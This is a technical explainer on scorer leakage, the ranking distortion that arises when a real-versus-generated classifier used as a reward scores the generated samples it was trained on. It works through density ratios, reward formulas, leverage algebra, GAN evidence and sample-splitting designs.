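# Scorer leakage: when a reward classifier ranks the generated samples it was trained on

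## How a classifier of real and generated samples becomes a reward

A generative model, or generator, learns from real data to produce similar new samples, such as table rows, text, images or sequences of robot actions. To improve a generator after its first training, developers need a measure of how good each sample is. People can be paid to rate images and essays, but human ratings don't work for a row of a census table, because a single row can look ordinary even when the table as a whole has far too many students. Developers can instead train a second model, a classifier, to tell real samples from generated ones. They turn its output into a reward, a number that further training pushes the generator to increase. Scorer leakage is a fault that arises when the classifier grades the same generated samples it was trained on, so that the grades partly reflect which samples it has memorised.

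The idea comes from generative adversarial networks. *Generative Adversarial Nets* (Goodfellow, Pouget-Abadie and colleagues, 2014) introduced them as a contest between a generator and a "discriminator" that estimates the probability that a sample came from the real data. In this design, the generator learns from the discriminator's gradient, which is how the discriminator's output would change if the sample changed slightly. This does not work directly for text, because the generator picks whole words, which can't be changed slightly. *Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) therefore uses the discriminator's score as a reward for reinforcement learning, which needs only one number for each finished sample.

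### One round of the loop

Long, Afonja and colleagues (2026) run such a loop in *Self-Improving Tabular Language Models via Iterative Reward-Guided Post-Training*. Their language models write each row of a table as a line of text, column by column. In each round, the current generator produces a pool of rows, and a classifier, the scorer, trains on real rows labeled 1 and generated rows labeled 0. By default, the scorer is a random forest, which averages the votes of 100 decision trees. For any row x, it returns D(x), its estimate of the probability that x is real. A formula converts D(x) into a reward, and the generated rows are ranked by reward. An update then makes the generator more likely to produce rows near the top of the ranking and less likely to produce rows near the bottom. The next round starts from the updated generator, with new rows and a new scorer. The default is five rounds.

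The loop is also used on data other than tables. *Fake it till You Make it* (Liu, Zhan and colleagues, 2025) trains a scorer to separate 500 chosen images from the output of image generators such as Stable Diffusion. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) labels human-written answers 1 and a language model's answers to the same prompts 0. The "real" samples can also come from a better model. In *TAD* (2026), a method for training robot controllers, the scorer separates a teacher's recorded behaviour from its student's.

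### What the score measures

Suppose the scorer trains on equal numbers of real and generated samples, and take one point x in the space of possible samples. Write p_real(x) for how densely real samples fall there and p_gen(x) for how densely generated ones do. The scorer's training objective is the log-probability it assigns to the correct labels, and the point x contributes to it

p_real(x) × log D(x) + p_gen(x) × log(1 − D(x)).

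Setting the derivative with respect to D(x) to zero gives the best possible score:

D(x) = p_real(x) / (p_real(x) + p_gen(x)).

Goodfellow and colleagues proved this for a discriminator that can take any value at any point. Dividing D(x) by 1 − D(x) cancels the denominators and leaves p_real(x) / p_gen(x). This is the density ratio, which measures how many times more common x is in the real data than in the generator's output. Samples of both kinds are enough to obtain it. Neither density has to be known, as *The Little Book of Generative AI Foundations* (2026) notes about the ideal discriminator.

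The ideal score shows which kinds of row the generator produces too often or too rarely, and by what factor. Suppose a census table has three kinds of row. Retired people make up 30% of the real table but only 10% of the generated one, students make up 10% of the real table but 30% of the generated one, and everyone else makes up 60% of both. Out of 1,000 real and 1,000 generated rows, 300 real and 100 generated rows describe retired people, so the ideal score for such a row is 300/400 = 0.75. The ratio is 0.75/0.25 = 3, which means the generator produces a third as many retired people as it should. Students score 100/400 = 0.25, a ratio of 1/3, so the generator produces three times as many students as it should. Everyone else scores 0.5, a ratio of 1, so the generator produces the right number of them.

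A score of 0.5 marks the rows that the generator produces in the right proportion only if the classifier is trained on equal numbers of real and generated rows. With two real rows for every generated one, the odds that each row is real double, though the order of the rows stays the same. *Right in the Right Way* keeps the numbers equal by drawing one model answer at random for each human answer.

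The argument so far assumes an ideal scorer with unlimited data, and the evidence on trained scorers is mixed. Liu and colleagues generated ten images for each prompt and ranked them by score. Higher-scoring images also did better on three independent models of human preference and on a standard measure of closeness to the target images. Beltran-Velez, Friedrich and colleagues (2026), in *The Reward Was in Your Data All Along*, compared four scorer designs for image generators. A scorer trained from scratch reached 95% accuracy on validation images but led to the worst generator of the four. A simple linear classifier on top of a frozen, pretrained vision model did far better. They argue that a classifier can separate real images from generated ones by artefacts that have nothing to do with visible quality. If so, a scorer can be highly accurate, even on images outside its training set, and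 still not be a useful reward.

### Two ways to turn the score into a reward

The log-odds reward is log(D(x) / (1 − D(x))), which for an ideal scorer equals the log of the density ratio. *TAD* and Beltran-Velez and colleagues both use it. Long and colleagues use an "indistinguishability" reward, 1 − 2|0.5 − D(x)|, which peaks at D(x) = 0.5, where the scorer cannot tell real samples from generated ones. The two rewards differ considerably on the census rows.

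| Score D(x) | Density ratio | Log-odds reward | Indistinguishability reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 99 | +4.60 | 0.02 |
| 0.75 (retired people) | 3 | +1.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.50 (everyone else) | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 0.25 (students) | 1/3 | −1.10 | 0.50 |
| 0.01 | 1/99 | −4.60 | 0.02 |

A generated sample that scores 0.99, meaning the scorer rates it as almost certainly real, gets the highest log-odds reward in the table. The indistinguishability formula gives it almost no reward, the same as an obvious fake.

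Beltran-Velez and colleagues derive the log-odds reward from a common training objective, which is to maximise the average reward minus a penalty for moving away from the original generator. The penalty is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. When reward and penalty carry equal weight, the best generator multiplies the original probability of each sample by e to the power of its reward, then rescales so that the probabilities sum to 1. With log-odds rewards, that multiplier is the density ratio. Retired people go from 10% to 10 × 3 = 30%, students go from 30% to 30 / 3 = 10%, everyone else stays at 60%, and the generated table matches the real one. With the indistinguishability reward, the same objective gives about 7% retired people, 22% students and 71% everyone else, so a generator that already produced too few retired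 people would produce even fewer.

The indistinguishability reward works better in practice than that arithmetic suggests. Below a score of 0.5, the formula reduces to 2 × D(x), which rises with the score, as the log-odds do. The two formulas therefore rank generated rows identically as long as nearly all of them score below 0.5. Long and colleagues' generators probably started close to that condition. Before the loop began, a separate classifier distinguished real rows from generated ones with an average AUC of about 0.82 across five tables. (AUC is the chance that a classifier scores a random positive example above a random negative one; guessing gives 0.5.) The two rankings differ more as the generator improves and more of its rows score above 0.5.

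The log-odds have no upper limit, so a few samples with scores near 1 can dominate an update. If those scores are wrong, the update trains the generator to reproduce the scorer's mistakes. *TAD* trains its scorer towards labels of 0.9 and 0.1 instead of 1 and 0. An ideal scorer trained this way would only give scores between 0.1 and 0.9, which would keep the log-odds between about −2.2 and +2.2.

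*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) instead uses log D(x) as the reward, which puts samples in the same order as the log-odds but flattens out near zero for the best ones. In *On Discovering Algorithms for Adversarial Imitation Learning*, Chirra, Teoh and colleagues (2025) describe several such formulas for programs that learn to act by copying an expert. They note that the log-odds encourage actions the expert takes more often than the learner and equally penalise actions the learner takes more often, while some alternatives mainly encourage or mainly penalise. These differences don't affect a method that uses only the ranking, as long as the formulas produce the same order.

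### From a ranking to an update

Long and colleagues' update is a method of this kind. After scoring, they sort the pool by reward and cut it into a top half and a bottom half. The generator is a language model, so it assigns a probability to any row, and so does the reference model, a frozen copy of the generator as it stood before the loop began. For each row y they compute

β × log(p_new(y) / p_ref(y)),

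where p_new is the probability under the generator in training, p_ref the probability under the reference model, and β a constant that sets the strength of the update. A positive value means that the row has become more likely than it was at the start. Each training step draws a small group of rows from each half (four by default), averages this quantity within each group, and changes the generator so that the average for the top group rises relative to the average for the bottom group.

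Training minimises the loss σ(low − high), where high and low are the two group averages and σ is the logistic function, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The generator and the reference model start the first round identical, so both averages are 0 and the loss is 0.5. If β = 1 and a few training steps make the top rows 1.22 times as likely as before and the bottom rows 0.82 times as likely, the averages become about +0.2 and −0.2, and the loss falls to about 0.40. Measuring against a fixed reference helps limit how far the generator drifts from what it learned from the real table.

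No gradient passes through the scorer. A row's reward affects the update only by deciding which half of the ranking the row lands in, so a scoring error matters only if it moves the row across the middle. Half the pool goes up and half goes down in every round, however good or bad the pool is overall. The ranking does contribute to the improvement. When Long and colleagues replaced the scores with random numbers on the Adult census table, the distance between real and generated data stayed at 0.059, compared with 0.028 when they used real scores.

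Instead of using the halves, Liu and colleagues keep the highest-scoring and the lowest-scoring image for each prompt. They train the generator to prefer the first to the second, or train it further on the best images.

### In-sample scores and scorer leakage

A classifier overfits when it learns details of its training samples that do not recur in fresh samples from the same source. If the census rows include exact ages, incomes and working hours, almost every row is unique. A scorer with enough capacity can then memorise that a certain generated row appeared once with the label 0 and never with the label 1, and give it a score near 0 whether it describes a retired person or a student. That score no longer reflects the density ratio. The scorer has no memorised label for a row outside the training set, so it has to score that row using whatever general pattern it has found.

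Goodfellow and colleagues warned in 2014 that training the discriminator to completion on a finite data set would overfit it, so they alternated a few steps of discriminator training with generator updates. *TAD* keeps the student's latest four batches in the scorer's training data to reduce overfitting to any one batch.

A scorer gives an in-sample score to a sample from its own training set and a held-out score to any other sample. The scorer pool is the set of generated samples that train the scorer. The update pool, which Long and colleagues call the alignment pool, is the set of generated samples that developers rank by reward and use to update the generator. Scorer leakage is the distortion of the reward ranking that occurs when the two pools are the same, so that every reward comes from an in-sample score.

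Nothing in the loop prevents the scorer from ranking the samples it was trained on, and reusing the pool avoids generating a second one. Goodfellow and colleagues' original algorithm for adversarial networks avoids this reuse for generated samples by drawing new random inputs, and so new samples, for each generator step, though they don't comment on it. Long and colleagues deliberately keep the pools separate, a practice known as sample splitting. Liu and colleagues' published algorithm generates samples, trains the scorer on them and then computes rewards "for all samples", with no step that separates the two uses. Leakage is therefore possible, but the algorithm doesn't show that any occurred.

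Scorer leakage is narrower than reward hacking, the exploitation of any flaw in a reward. In reward hacking, a generator drifts towards samples that the scorer overrates, which can happen even when every score is held-out. Scorer leakage also differs from test data entering a training set, because it corrupts the reward during training rather than inflating the measured performance of a finished model.

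## How reusing samples distorts the ranking

Memorisation distorts the ranking by lowering the scores of some generated samples more than others. If it lowered them all by the same factor, their order would not change, and Long and colleagues' update uses only the order of the rewards. For least squares and ridge regression, two of the simplest methods that can serve as a scorer, algebra gives the exact reduction for each sample.

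### The weight of a sample's own label

Both methods score a sample by a weighted sum of its features, such as age, income and a 0-or-1 column for each occupation. Least squares picks the weights that minimise the total squared difference between scores and labels. Ridge regression adds a penalty, λ times the sum of the squared weights, which keeps the weights small. With labels of 0 and 1, either method works as a classifier, though scores can fall slightly outside that range.

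Take one sample and train the scorer on all the others, so that the sample's score is held-out. Hastie (2020), in *Ridge Regularization*, works out what happens when the sample joins the training set, with an argument he credits to Golub and colleagues. First add the sample with its own held-out score as its label. The existing fit already passes exactly through that point, so nothing changes. Then replace this made-up label with the true one. In both methods a score is a weighted sum of all the training labels, so the sample's score moves by the change in its label times the weight, h, that its own label carries. The result is

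in-sample score = (1 − h) × held-out score + h × own label.

The weight h is the sample's leverage, xᵀ(XᵀX + λI)⁻¹x, where x holds the sample's features, X holds the features of the whole training set and I is the identity matrix. Setting λ to zero gives the least-squares version. Leverage lies between 0 and 1 and depends only on the features, not the labels. Dempster, Webb and Schmidt (2024), in *Prevalidated Ridge Regression is a Highly-Efficient Drop-In Replacement for Logistic Regression*, prove the same identity in a different arrangement. *Designing for Prediction* (2026) does too, and notes that the identity holds exactly for any set of feature values.

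None of these works deals with generated samples, but applying the formula to them is simple. A generated sample has the label 0, so the last term is zero and the sample's in-sample score is (1 − h) times its held-out score. A leverage of 0.1 lowers the score by a tenth, and a leverage of 0.5 halves it. The scores of real samples shift towards 1 instead, but the loop never ranks those samples.

The exact formula needs squared error, but the direction of the effect holds for any scorer that reaches the minimum of its training loss, including the log-probability loss. Training such a scorer on a generated sample can only lower that sample's score or leave it unchanged. Suppose instead that the score rose. The sample's own loss would then be higher than under the old scorer, and the loss on the other samples could not be lower, because the old scorer had already minimised it. The old scorer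 would therefore have a lower total loss, so the new one could not be the best fit. Neural networks rarely reach the exact minimum, so for them this derivation is only a guide.

### When the order changes

If every generated sample has the same leverage, the formula multiplies all their scores by the same number, which moves them closer to zero but keeps their order. Unequal leverage can reorder them. Suppose row A has a held-out score of 0.45 and a leverage of 0.5, while row B has a held-out score of 0.35 and a leverage of 0.1. In-sample, A scores 0.5 × 0.45 = 0.225 and B scores 0.9 × 0.35 = 0.315, so A wrongly ranks below B. If the middle of the ranking lies between them, the update makes B more likely and A less likely, even though A is the better row.

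In general, A drops below B when B's held-out score, divided by A's, exceeds (1 − h_A)/(1 − h_B). In the example, the ratio of scores is 0.78, well above the threshold of 0.56. With leverages of 0.01 for A and 0 for B, the order would flip only if the two held-out scores were within 1% of each other.

Equal leverage is harmless except under the indistinguishability reward, which peaks at a score of 0.5. Suppose two rows have held-out scores of 0.8 and 0.5, both with leverage 0.5. Their held-out rewards are 0.4 and 1.0. Their in-sample scores are 0.4 and 0.25, which give rewards of 0.8 and 0.5. The ranking by reward is reversed even though the ranking by score is unchanged. This can happen only when some held-out scores are above 0.5.

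### Which samples lose most

Leverage is high for unusual samples because the scorer has few similar samples to learn from, so its score for each one depends heavily on that sample's own label. The textbook *Linear Model and Extensions* (2024) describes leverage as a measure of whether a sample's features make it an outlier.

For example, a least-squares scorer whose only features are the occupation columns gives each row the share of real rows among all training rows with that occupation. In an occupation with 10 training rows, each label makes up a tenth of the average, so the leverage is 0.1. Suppose the generator produces every occupation in exactly the right proportion. For a generated row in this occupation, half of the other nine rows, or 4.5, are real on average. Its held-out score therefore averages 4.5/9 = 0.5, as it should, but its in-sample score averages 4.5/10 = 0.45. This gap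 is much larger for rarer occupations.

| Training rows in the occupation | Leverage | Average held-out score | Average in-sample score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.50 | 0.4995 |
| 10 | 0.1 | 0.50 | 0.45 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 |

Even when there is nothing to correct, the ranking tends to put rows from rare occupations near the bottom, and the update makes the generator produce fewer of them. Over several rounds, this could reduce the diversity of the generated table. The loss probably wouldn't keep growing if a new scorer is trained each round, because an occupation that has become too rare among the generated rows has a higher density ratio, which pushes its score back up. Both effects are inferred from the formula, not from an experiment.

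Marking down unusual rows might occasionally help, because some of them are generator mistakes, such as a six-year-old widow with a full-time job. But leverage doesn't depend on labels, so it can't separate a mistake from an accurate copy of something rare.

### From almost no effect to an empty ranking

In least squares, the leverages of the training samples sum to the number of parameters, as long as no feature is a linear combination of the others, so the mean leverage is the number of parameters divided by the number of samples. A scorer with 50 parameters and 10,000 training samples, real and generated together, has a mean leverage of 0.005. A typical held-out score of 0.45 becomes about 0.448 in-sample, so reuse is nearly harmless.

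The mean can hide a few badly affected rows, but the fixed total limits how many. With a total of 50, at most 100 of the 10,000 samples can have a leverage of 0.5 or more, and at most 500 can have 0.1 or more. The badly affected rows would be the rarest in the table, so there can be a real loss among them even when the average effect is harmless.

Adding parameters raises the mean leverage. Once a linear scorer has as many independent parameters as samples, least squares can fit every label exactly. Every leverage is then 1 and every generated sample scores 0, so the sorting program orders them arbitrarily. An update based on this ranking is no better than one based on random numbers. Long and colleagues tried random numbers on the Adult table and found no improvement.

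In *Improving Generalization and Stability of Generative Adversarial Networks*, Thanh-Tung, Tran and Venkatesh (2019) prove that, for continuous data such as images, a finite set of real samples and a finite set of generated ones have no member in common, with probability 1, even if both come from the same distribution. A sufficiently flexible discriminator can therefore give every real training sample 1 and every generated one 0. Its scores on the training data then carry no information about how close the generator has come to the real distribution. In a table with few columns, however, a generated row can be identical to a real one, and a scorer must give both the same score.

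A scorer with zero training error can still score new samples well. Hastie fitted regression models with more and more parameters to 100 data points. The training error fell to zero at 100 parameters and stayed there. The error on new data rose sharply near 100 parameters, then fell again as he added more. He also notes that practitioners train deep networks to zero training error and find that they do very well on test data. High test accuracy is therefore no evidence that a scorer's ranking of its own training samples is meaningful.

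Dempster and colleagues encountered the gap between in-sample and held-out scores when classifying images of handwritten digits, using between 256 and 16,384 features. They wanted to turn ridge scores into probabilities by multiplying them by a constant. Choosing the constant from in-sample scores led to overfitting, but choosing it from held-out scores, which the identity supplies without retraining, gave results close to those of logistic regression, a standard classifier that produces probabilities directly. This shows that in-sample scores from a simple linear model can cause overfitting in a second stage of training, though the experiment didn't involve a generator or a ranking.

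### What a weaker ranking costs the generator

The purpose of the ranking is to put better samples in the top half. Suppose that score and true quality are jointly normal with correlation r, where quality could be, for example, the true log density ratio. A standard normal variable averages √(2/π), or about 0.80, over its upper half. Quality rises by r standard deviations for each standard deviation of score, so the mean quality of the top half exceeds the mean of the pool by

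0.80 × r standard deviations.

When the scorer's correlation with quality (r) is 0.6, the top half of the ranked samples averages 0.48 standard deviations above the mean quality, and the bottom half averages the same amount below it. At r = 0.2, each half is only 0.16 standard deviations from the mean, so the quality gap between the two groups used in the update is a third as large.

How far leakage lowers r depends on how much leverage varies. Write m and v for the mean and variance of leverage across the update pool, and μ and σ for the mean and standard deviation of the held-out scores. If leverage is unrelated to both score and quality, the correlation between in-sample and held-out scores is

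(1 − m)σ / √((1 − m)²σ² + v(μ² + σ²)),

and leakage multiplies r by this factor. When all leverages are equal, v is zero and the factor is 1, which agrees with the earlier result that equal leverage keeps the order. With held-out scores averaging 0.35 with a standard deviation of 0.1, and leverages averaging 0.3 with a standard deviation of 0.2, the factor is 0.69. A correlation of 0.6 falls to about 0.42 and the gain from 0.48 to roughly 0.33 standard deviations. These inputs are illustrative, and in a real table leverage is unlikely to be unrelated to quality. If rare rows are mostly faithful, the loss is larger than the formula gives, and if they are mostly mistakes, it is smaller.

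Li, Zhao and colleagues (2023), in *Internally Rewarded Reinforcement Learning*, measured how a poor reward affects learning in a different setting. They trained a program to move a small window around a cluttered image until a classifier could recognise the digit in it. The classifier supplied the reward and trained at the same time as the program. When they replaced it with a classifier from a finished run, the program learned faster and became more accurate. The original classifier's errors came from having learned too little, not from memorising its training data. The result supports the link between reward noise and slow learning, but doesn't show how much leakage adds to that noise.

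### What neural scorers memorise

Neural classifiers are capable of the extreme case. *An empirical study on evaluation metrics of generative adversarial networks* (2018) cites earlier work by Zhang and colleagues in which networks reached zero training error but did no better than guessing on new data. The evidence on discriminators, which do the same job as scorers, comes mostly from image generators, and nearly all of it concerns real images. *Preserving Privacy in GANs Against Membership Inference Attack* (2023) explains that overfitting in this literature usually means a gap between the discriminator's output on real training samples and its output on real test samples.

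The clearest measurement of discriminator memorisation is in *Large Scale GAN Training for High Fidelity Natural Image Synthesis* (2018), which introduced the image generator BigGAN. Its discriminators correctly classified more than 98% of the real images in the training set of ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, but only 50 to 55% of those in the validation set, about what guessing would achieve. The gap appeared with every kind of regularisation (constraints that discourage memorising) tested in the paper. BigGAN still produced the best images of its time, so a discriminator that has memorised its real training images can evidently give a generator useful feedback on new samples.

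Karras, Aittala and colleagues (2020), in *Training Generative Adversarial Networks with Limited Data*, observed the same problem as it developed. They trained face generators on subsets of a collection of 70,000 photographs. In every run, image quality improved at first and then got worse, and the decline began earlier with smaller subsets. Meanwhile, the discriminator's scores for real validation images drifted towards its scores for generated ones, because this discriminator too was memorising the real images it was trained on.

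Two related papers on medical-style image segmentation report the losses on real and generated samples separately. In *Re-using Adversarial Mask Discriminators for Test-time Training under Distribution Shifts* (2021), the generator draws masks (outlines that mark objects in an image), and the discriminator distinguishes them from masks drawn by people. *Stop Throwing Away Discriminators! Re-using Adversaries for Test-Time Training* (2021) shows a run in which the discriminator memorised the real training examples. On validation data, it called the real examples fake but still classified the generated ones correctly, so there was no visible gap between training and validation accuracy on generated examples. That doesn't rule out leakage, because a discriminator can call every generated sample fake, whether or not it trained on that sample, and still rank the samples differently.

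Discriminators in adversarial networks probably memorise real samples more than generated ones because they train on the same real images repeatedly, while the generator supplies new images at every step. A scorer that trains to convergence on one fixed pool per round reuses its generated samples as often as its real ones, so it has the same opportunity to memorise both. This is an inference from how the two procedures work, and the image studies don't test it.

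Thanh-Tung and colleagues' analysis covers generated samples, since their proof treats both classes alike. They also trained a small network with two hidden layers on samples from two overlapping bell-shaped distributions. After 10,000 training steps, its scores looked very different from the ideal ones, and a larger sample did not fix this. However, this was a toy example with a known ideal answer, and they measured the shape of the whole score surface, not the ranking of a pool.

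Even if the discriminator memorises its training images, the generator does not necessarily do so. The 2018 study of evaluation metrics trained two image generators on as few as 2,000 images and compared their output with the training images and with real validation images. The two comparisons gave almost the same values. This result applies only to the finished generators, not to the scores that guided their training.

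### The case that leakage is negligible

A developer could defend reusing the pool by arguing that the pool is large, that the scorer passes over it only once, or that the scorer is small or regularised. By the formula, reuse is harmless if every leverage is close to zero, or if the leverages are all similar and the reward preserves the order of the scores. Each defence therefore depends on whether the property it cites produces one of these conditions.

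A large pool reduces the distortion only if it is large relative to the scorer. If the number of parameters stays the same, ten times as many samples cut a least-squares scorer's mean leverage to a tenth. Karras and colleagues' results fit this pattern. Randomly altering the images to prevent memorising helped a great deal with 2,000 training images. It did harm with 140,000 (the full collection plus mirror images), where there was presumably little overfitting left to prevent. But BigGAN's discriminators memorised ImageNet, which is far larger. A pool of 10,000 samples is very large for a scorer with 50 parameters, but its size doesn't rule out distortion for one with 10 million. The random forest in Long and colleagues' loop has no comparable parameter count, so this calculation can't show that its pool is large enough either.

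The case for a single pass is better, and a short derivation shows why. Let a linear scorer with squared error learn from one sample at a time, with learning rate η. Training on a sample changes its score from s to

(1 − a) × s + a × own label, where a = η × (sum of the sample's squared features).

This has the same form as the leverage formula, and s is a held-out score because the scorer has not yet used this sample. With η = 0.001 and squared features that add up to 50, a is 0.05, so one pass removes 5% of a generated sample's score. Later samples with similar features dilute this effect, but an unusual sample has few of them. If it has none, 20 passes remove 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, of its score. A single pass at a low learning rate therefore causes little leakage, while repeated passes lower the scores of unusual samples most. Thanh-Tung and colleagues likewise argue that limiting the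 number of discriminator updates reduces overfitting, and prove a version of this for the linear case.

Regularisation lowers leverage in ridge regression by shrinking each independent direction in the feature data by a factor d²/(d² + λ), where d² measures how much the training samples vary in that direction. Rare features shrink most because few samples vary in their directions. In the occupation example, a penalty of λ = 10 cuts the leverage of a row in a two-row occupation from 0.5 to about 0.08. However, the scorer then learns almost nothing about that occupation from its two rows, so even a held-out score would carry little information about it.

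The evidence on regularisation for neural scorers is mixed. BigGAN's discriminators memorised real images under every strategy the paper tried, and penalties strong enough to keep training stable made the generated images much worse. A small classifier on top of a frozen, pretrained network looks more promising. *Ensembling Off-the-shelf Models for GAN Training* (2021) tested such discriminators on 1,000 photographs of faces, and they were markedly more accurate on real validation images than a standard discriminator with random image alterations. This test also covered only real images.

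The successful linear scorer of Beltran-Velez and colleagues is small in this sense, but their method doesn't reuse samples, so it isn't evidence that small scorers can do so safely. At each step, the scorer trains on newly drawn images from the original generator, and the rewards go to images that the generator produces later. "Small" is also a loose description, because the scorer learns separate weights for each class of image. The formula depends on the number of parameters free to fit the data, relative to the number of samples, and a linear scorer with enough features can memorise its pool as thoroughly as a deep network.

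## Sample splitting: designs, costs and limits

Sample splitting removes scorer leakage because a row outside the scorer's training set contributes no label to the fit, so its leverage is zero.

### What a split guarantees

After training, the scorer is a fixed function from rows to scores. If the generator then produces a new row independently of the training set, that row's score depends only on its features and the labels of other rows. The scorer may have memorised its training rows and be badly wrong near them, but it is equally wrong for every new row with the same features.

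Sample splitting removes a bias but leaves noise. If an occupation has only two training rows and the generator produces it in the right proportion, each of those rows is equally likely to be real or generated. A new row from the occupation therefore scores 0, 0.5 or 1, with probabilities of 1/4, 1/2 and 1/4. The average is 0.5, the correct value, whereas the in-sample average is 0.25. But half the time, new rows from the occupation either all score 0 or all score 1.

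A held-out score can also measure the wrong thing, and splitting the sample does not prevent this. In *Revisiting Classifier Two-Sample Tests*, Lopez-Paz and Oquab (2016) trained image generators of varying quality, then trained classifiers to tell their output from real photographs and scored the classifiers on held-out images. Classifiers that worked directly on pixels were almost perfectly accurate however good the images looked, because the generators left a faint checkerboard pattern. The classifiers began to separate good generators from poor ones only when they used features from a network pretrained on photographs.

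### Four ways to split

The simplest design uses two fresh pools. In each round, Long and colleagues sample the scorer pool and the update pool independently from the current generator and rank only the update pool. This design fails if the code resets the random seed before each pool, because the generator then produces the same rows twice and the scorer ranks samples it was trained on.

Developers can instead generate one pool, shuffle it and cut it in half. If the rows are independent draws, this is equivalent to drawing two fresh pools of half the size. Shuffling matters when the generator works through a list of prompts in order, because the two halves would otherwise cover different prompts. Both designs train the scorer on half of the rows and leave that half out of the update.

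Cross-fitting lets every row take part in both steps. With five folds, it works as follows:

1. Shuffle the pool and divide it into five equal folds.
2. Set one fold aside and train a scorer on real rows and the other four folds.
3. Score the fold that was set aside.
4. Repeat until every fold has scores.

Every score is now held-out, but the scores come from five different scorers, which may not share a scale. If two scorers order all rows identically but one scores every row 0.05 higher, and scores within each fold have a standard deviation of 0.1, ranking their two folds together would put about 60% of the higher-scored fold in the top half and 40% of the other. Ranking each fold separately and taking the top half of each avoids this problem. It introduces little error when the folds are random, because in a fold of 2,000 rows from a pool of 10,000, the share that truly belongs in the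 top half has a standard deviation of about one percentage point around 50%.

Even with ranking within folds, the indistinguishability reward peaks in the right place only if the scorer trains on equal numbers of real and generated rows. If each scorer trains on 8,000 generated rows, developers should draw 8,000 real rows at random for each one.

Out-of-bag scoring is available when the scorer is a random forest. Each tree trains on a bootstrap sample, which is N rows drawn at random with replacement from the N rows of the training set. The chance that a tree misses a given row is (1 − 1/N)^N, or about 37%. Hediger, Michel and Näf (2019), in *On the Use of Random Forest for Two-Sample Testing*, score each row using only the trees that missed it, so one forest gives a held-out score to every row it trained on.

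The drawback is that fewer trees score each row, about 37 in a forest of 100. If each tree votes 0 or 1 and the row's score is around 0.4, the standard error from the limited number of votes is 0.08, compared with 0.05 for 100 votes. Growing about 270 trees restores the lost precision.

Long and colleagues' default forest has no depth limit, so its trees keep splitting until every leaf contains only one label, unless identical rows have different labels. A tree therefore normally gives a score of 0 to any generated row it was trained on. This makes the row's ordinary in-sample score about 0.37 times its out-of-bag score, a leverage of about 0.63 for nearly every row. As argued earlier, such uniform leverage does little harm to the order of the scores, but it can reverse the order of the indistinguishability rewards.

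The table compares the designs on a budget of 10,000 generated rows.

| Design | Generated rows per scorer | Rows in the ranking | Scorers to train |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reuse, no split | 10,000 | 10,000 | 1 |
| Two fresh pools | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| One pool cut in half | 5,000 | 5,000 | 1 |
| Cross-fitting, 2 folds | 5,000 | 10,000 | 2 |
| Cross-fitting, 5 folds | 8,000 | 10,000 | 5 |
| Cross-fitting, 10 folds | 9,000 | 10,000 | 10 |
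| Out-of-bag | about 6,300 per tree | 10,000 | 1 forest |

Training on fewer rows makes the scorer noisier. If the noise variance in the scores is inversely proportional to the number of training rows, and is a quarter of the true signal's variance at 10,000 rows, then halving the training set lowers the correlation between score and quality by about 9%, while five-fold cross-fitting lowers it by about 2%. Leakage lowered the same correlation by 31% in the earlier example of uneven leverage, so even halving the training set would do less harm there. For a scorer with 50 parameters, where the typical leverage is 0.005, halving the pool would probably do more harm than reusing it. These figures are illustrative, and the right choice depends on a scorer's actual noise and leverage.

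### Extra samples or extra scorers

The fastest design depends on whether generating rows or training scorers takes longer. On the Adult census table, Long and colleagues report about 12 minutes per round on one graphics card. Generating rows takes about 6 minutes, scoring them 20 seconds, forming the groups 5 seconds and updating the generator 5 minutes. They don't report the pool sizes, whether the 6 minutes cover both pools, or whether the 20 seconds include training the scorer, so comparing the designs' running times requires assumptions.

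Suppose that the two pools are the same size, that the 6 minutes of generation cover both, and that the 20 seconds per scorer include training. Cross-fitting on a single pool then ranks just as many rows and saves 3 minutes of generation. Five folds require four extra scorers, which take at most 80 seconds, so the net saving is at least 100 seconds. The net saving disappears at nine extra scorers, or ten folds. If the 6 minutes cover only one pool, cross-fitting saves 6 minutes of generation, and the net saving disappears at 18 extra scorers. Out-of-bag scoring saves the same generation time and needs more trees but no extra scorer.

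A second pool is the better choice if the scorer is slow to train. Five-fold cross-fitting saves 3 minutes but requires training four extra scorers, so it loses its advantage once each scorer takes more than 45 seconds. A forest of 100 trees will usually train faster than that on a table of this size, but fine-tuning a large neural network as a scorer usually takes longer.

Saving time is a weak argument for reusing the pool on a table like Adult. Even if a second pool adds 6 minutes per round, the split adds only 30 minutes over five rounds, compared with the 4 to 6 hours that Long and colleagues' initial fine-tuning of the generator takes.

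### Precedents in statistics and reinforcement learning

Statisticians faced the same choice in classifier two-sample tests, which check whether two samples come from the same distribution by training a classifier to tell them apart. Lopez-Paz and Oquab trace the idea to a 2003 paper by Jerome Friedman. *Two-sample test based on Self-Organizing Maps* (2022) describes the original proposal as training the classifier on the complete pooled sample and then using it to score every point in that sample, as a loop without a split does. To correct the test for memorisation, the statistician shuffles the labels and retrains the classifier many times to see how large a difference memorisation produces on its own. This doesn't correct a ranking, because the statistician can't tell from the shuffled runs which rows were misranked.

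Lopez-Paz and Oquab's version trains on one part of the data and measures accuracy on the rest. If the two distributions are identical, each held-out guess is a fair coin toss, so the accuracy on n test rows averages 0.5 with a standard deviation of 1/(2√n). They derive an approximate formula for the test's power, the chance that it detects a real difference. For a classifier with a true accuracy of 55% and a false-alarm rate of 5%, the formula gives a power of 94% with 1,000 test rows but only 47% with 250. Moving rows from testing to training improves the classifier but makes the accuracy estimate less precise. The formula applies to average accuracy over a whole sample and doesn't show that individual scores are in the right order.

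Hediger and colleagues avoid this trade-off by using out-of-bag scores. In simulations, these gave their test substantially more power than holding out part of the data did. But because the rows share trees, the out-of-bag errors depend on one another in a complicated way, so Hediger and colleagues have to shuffle the labels and retrain to find out what the test would give by chance. A reward loop doesn't need this step, because each row's score is still computed without that row's own label.

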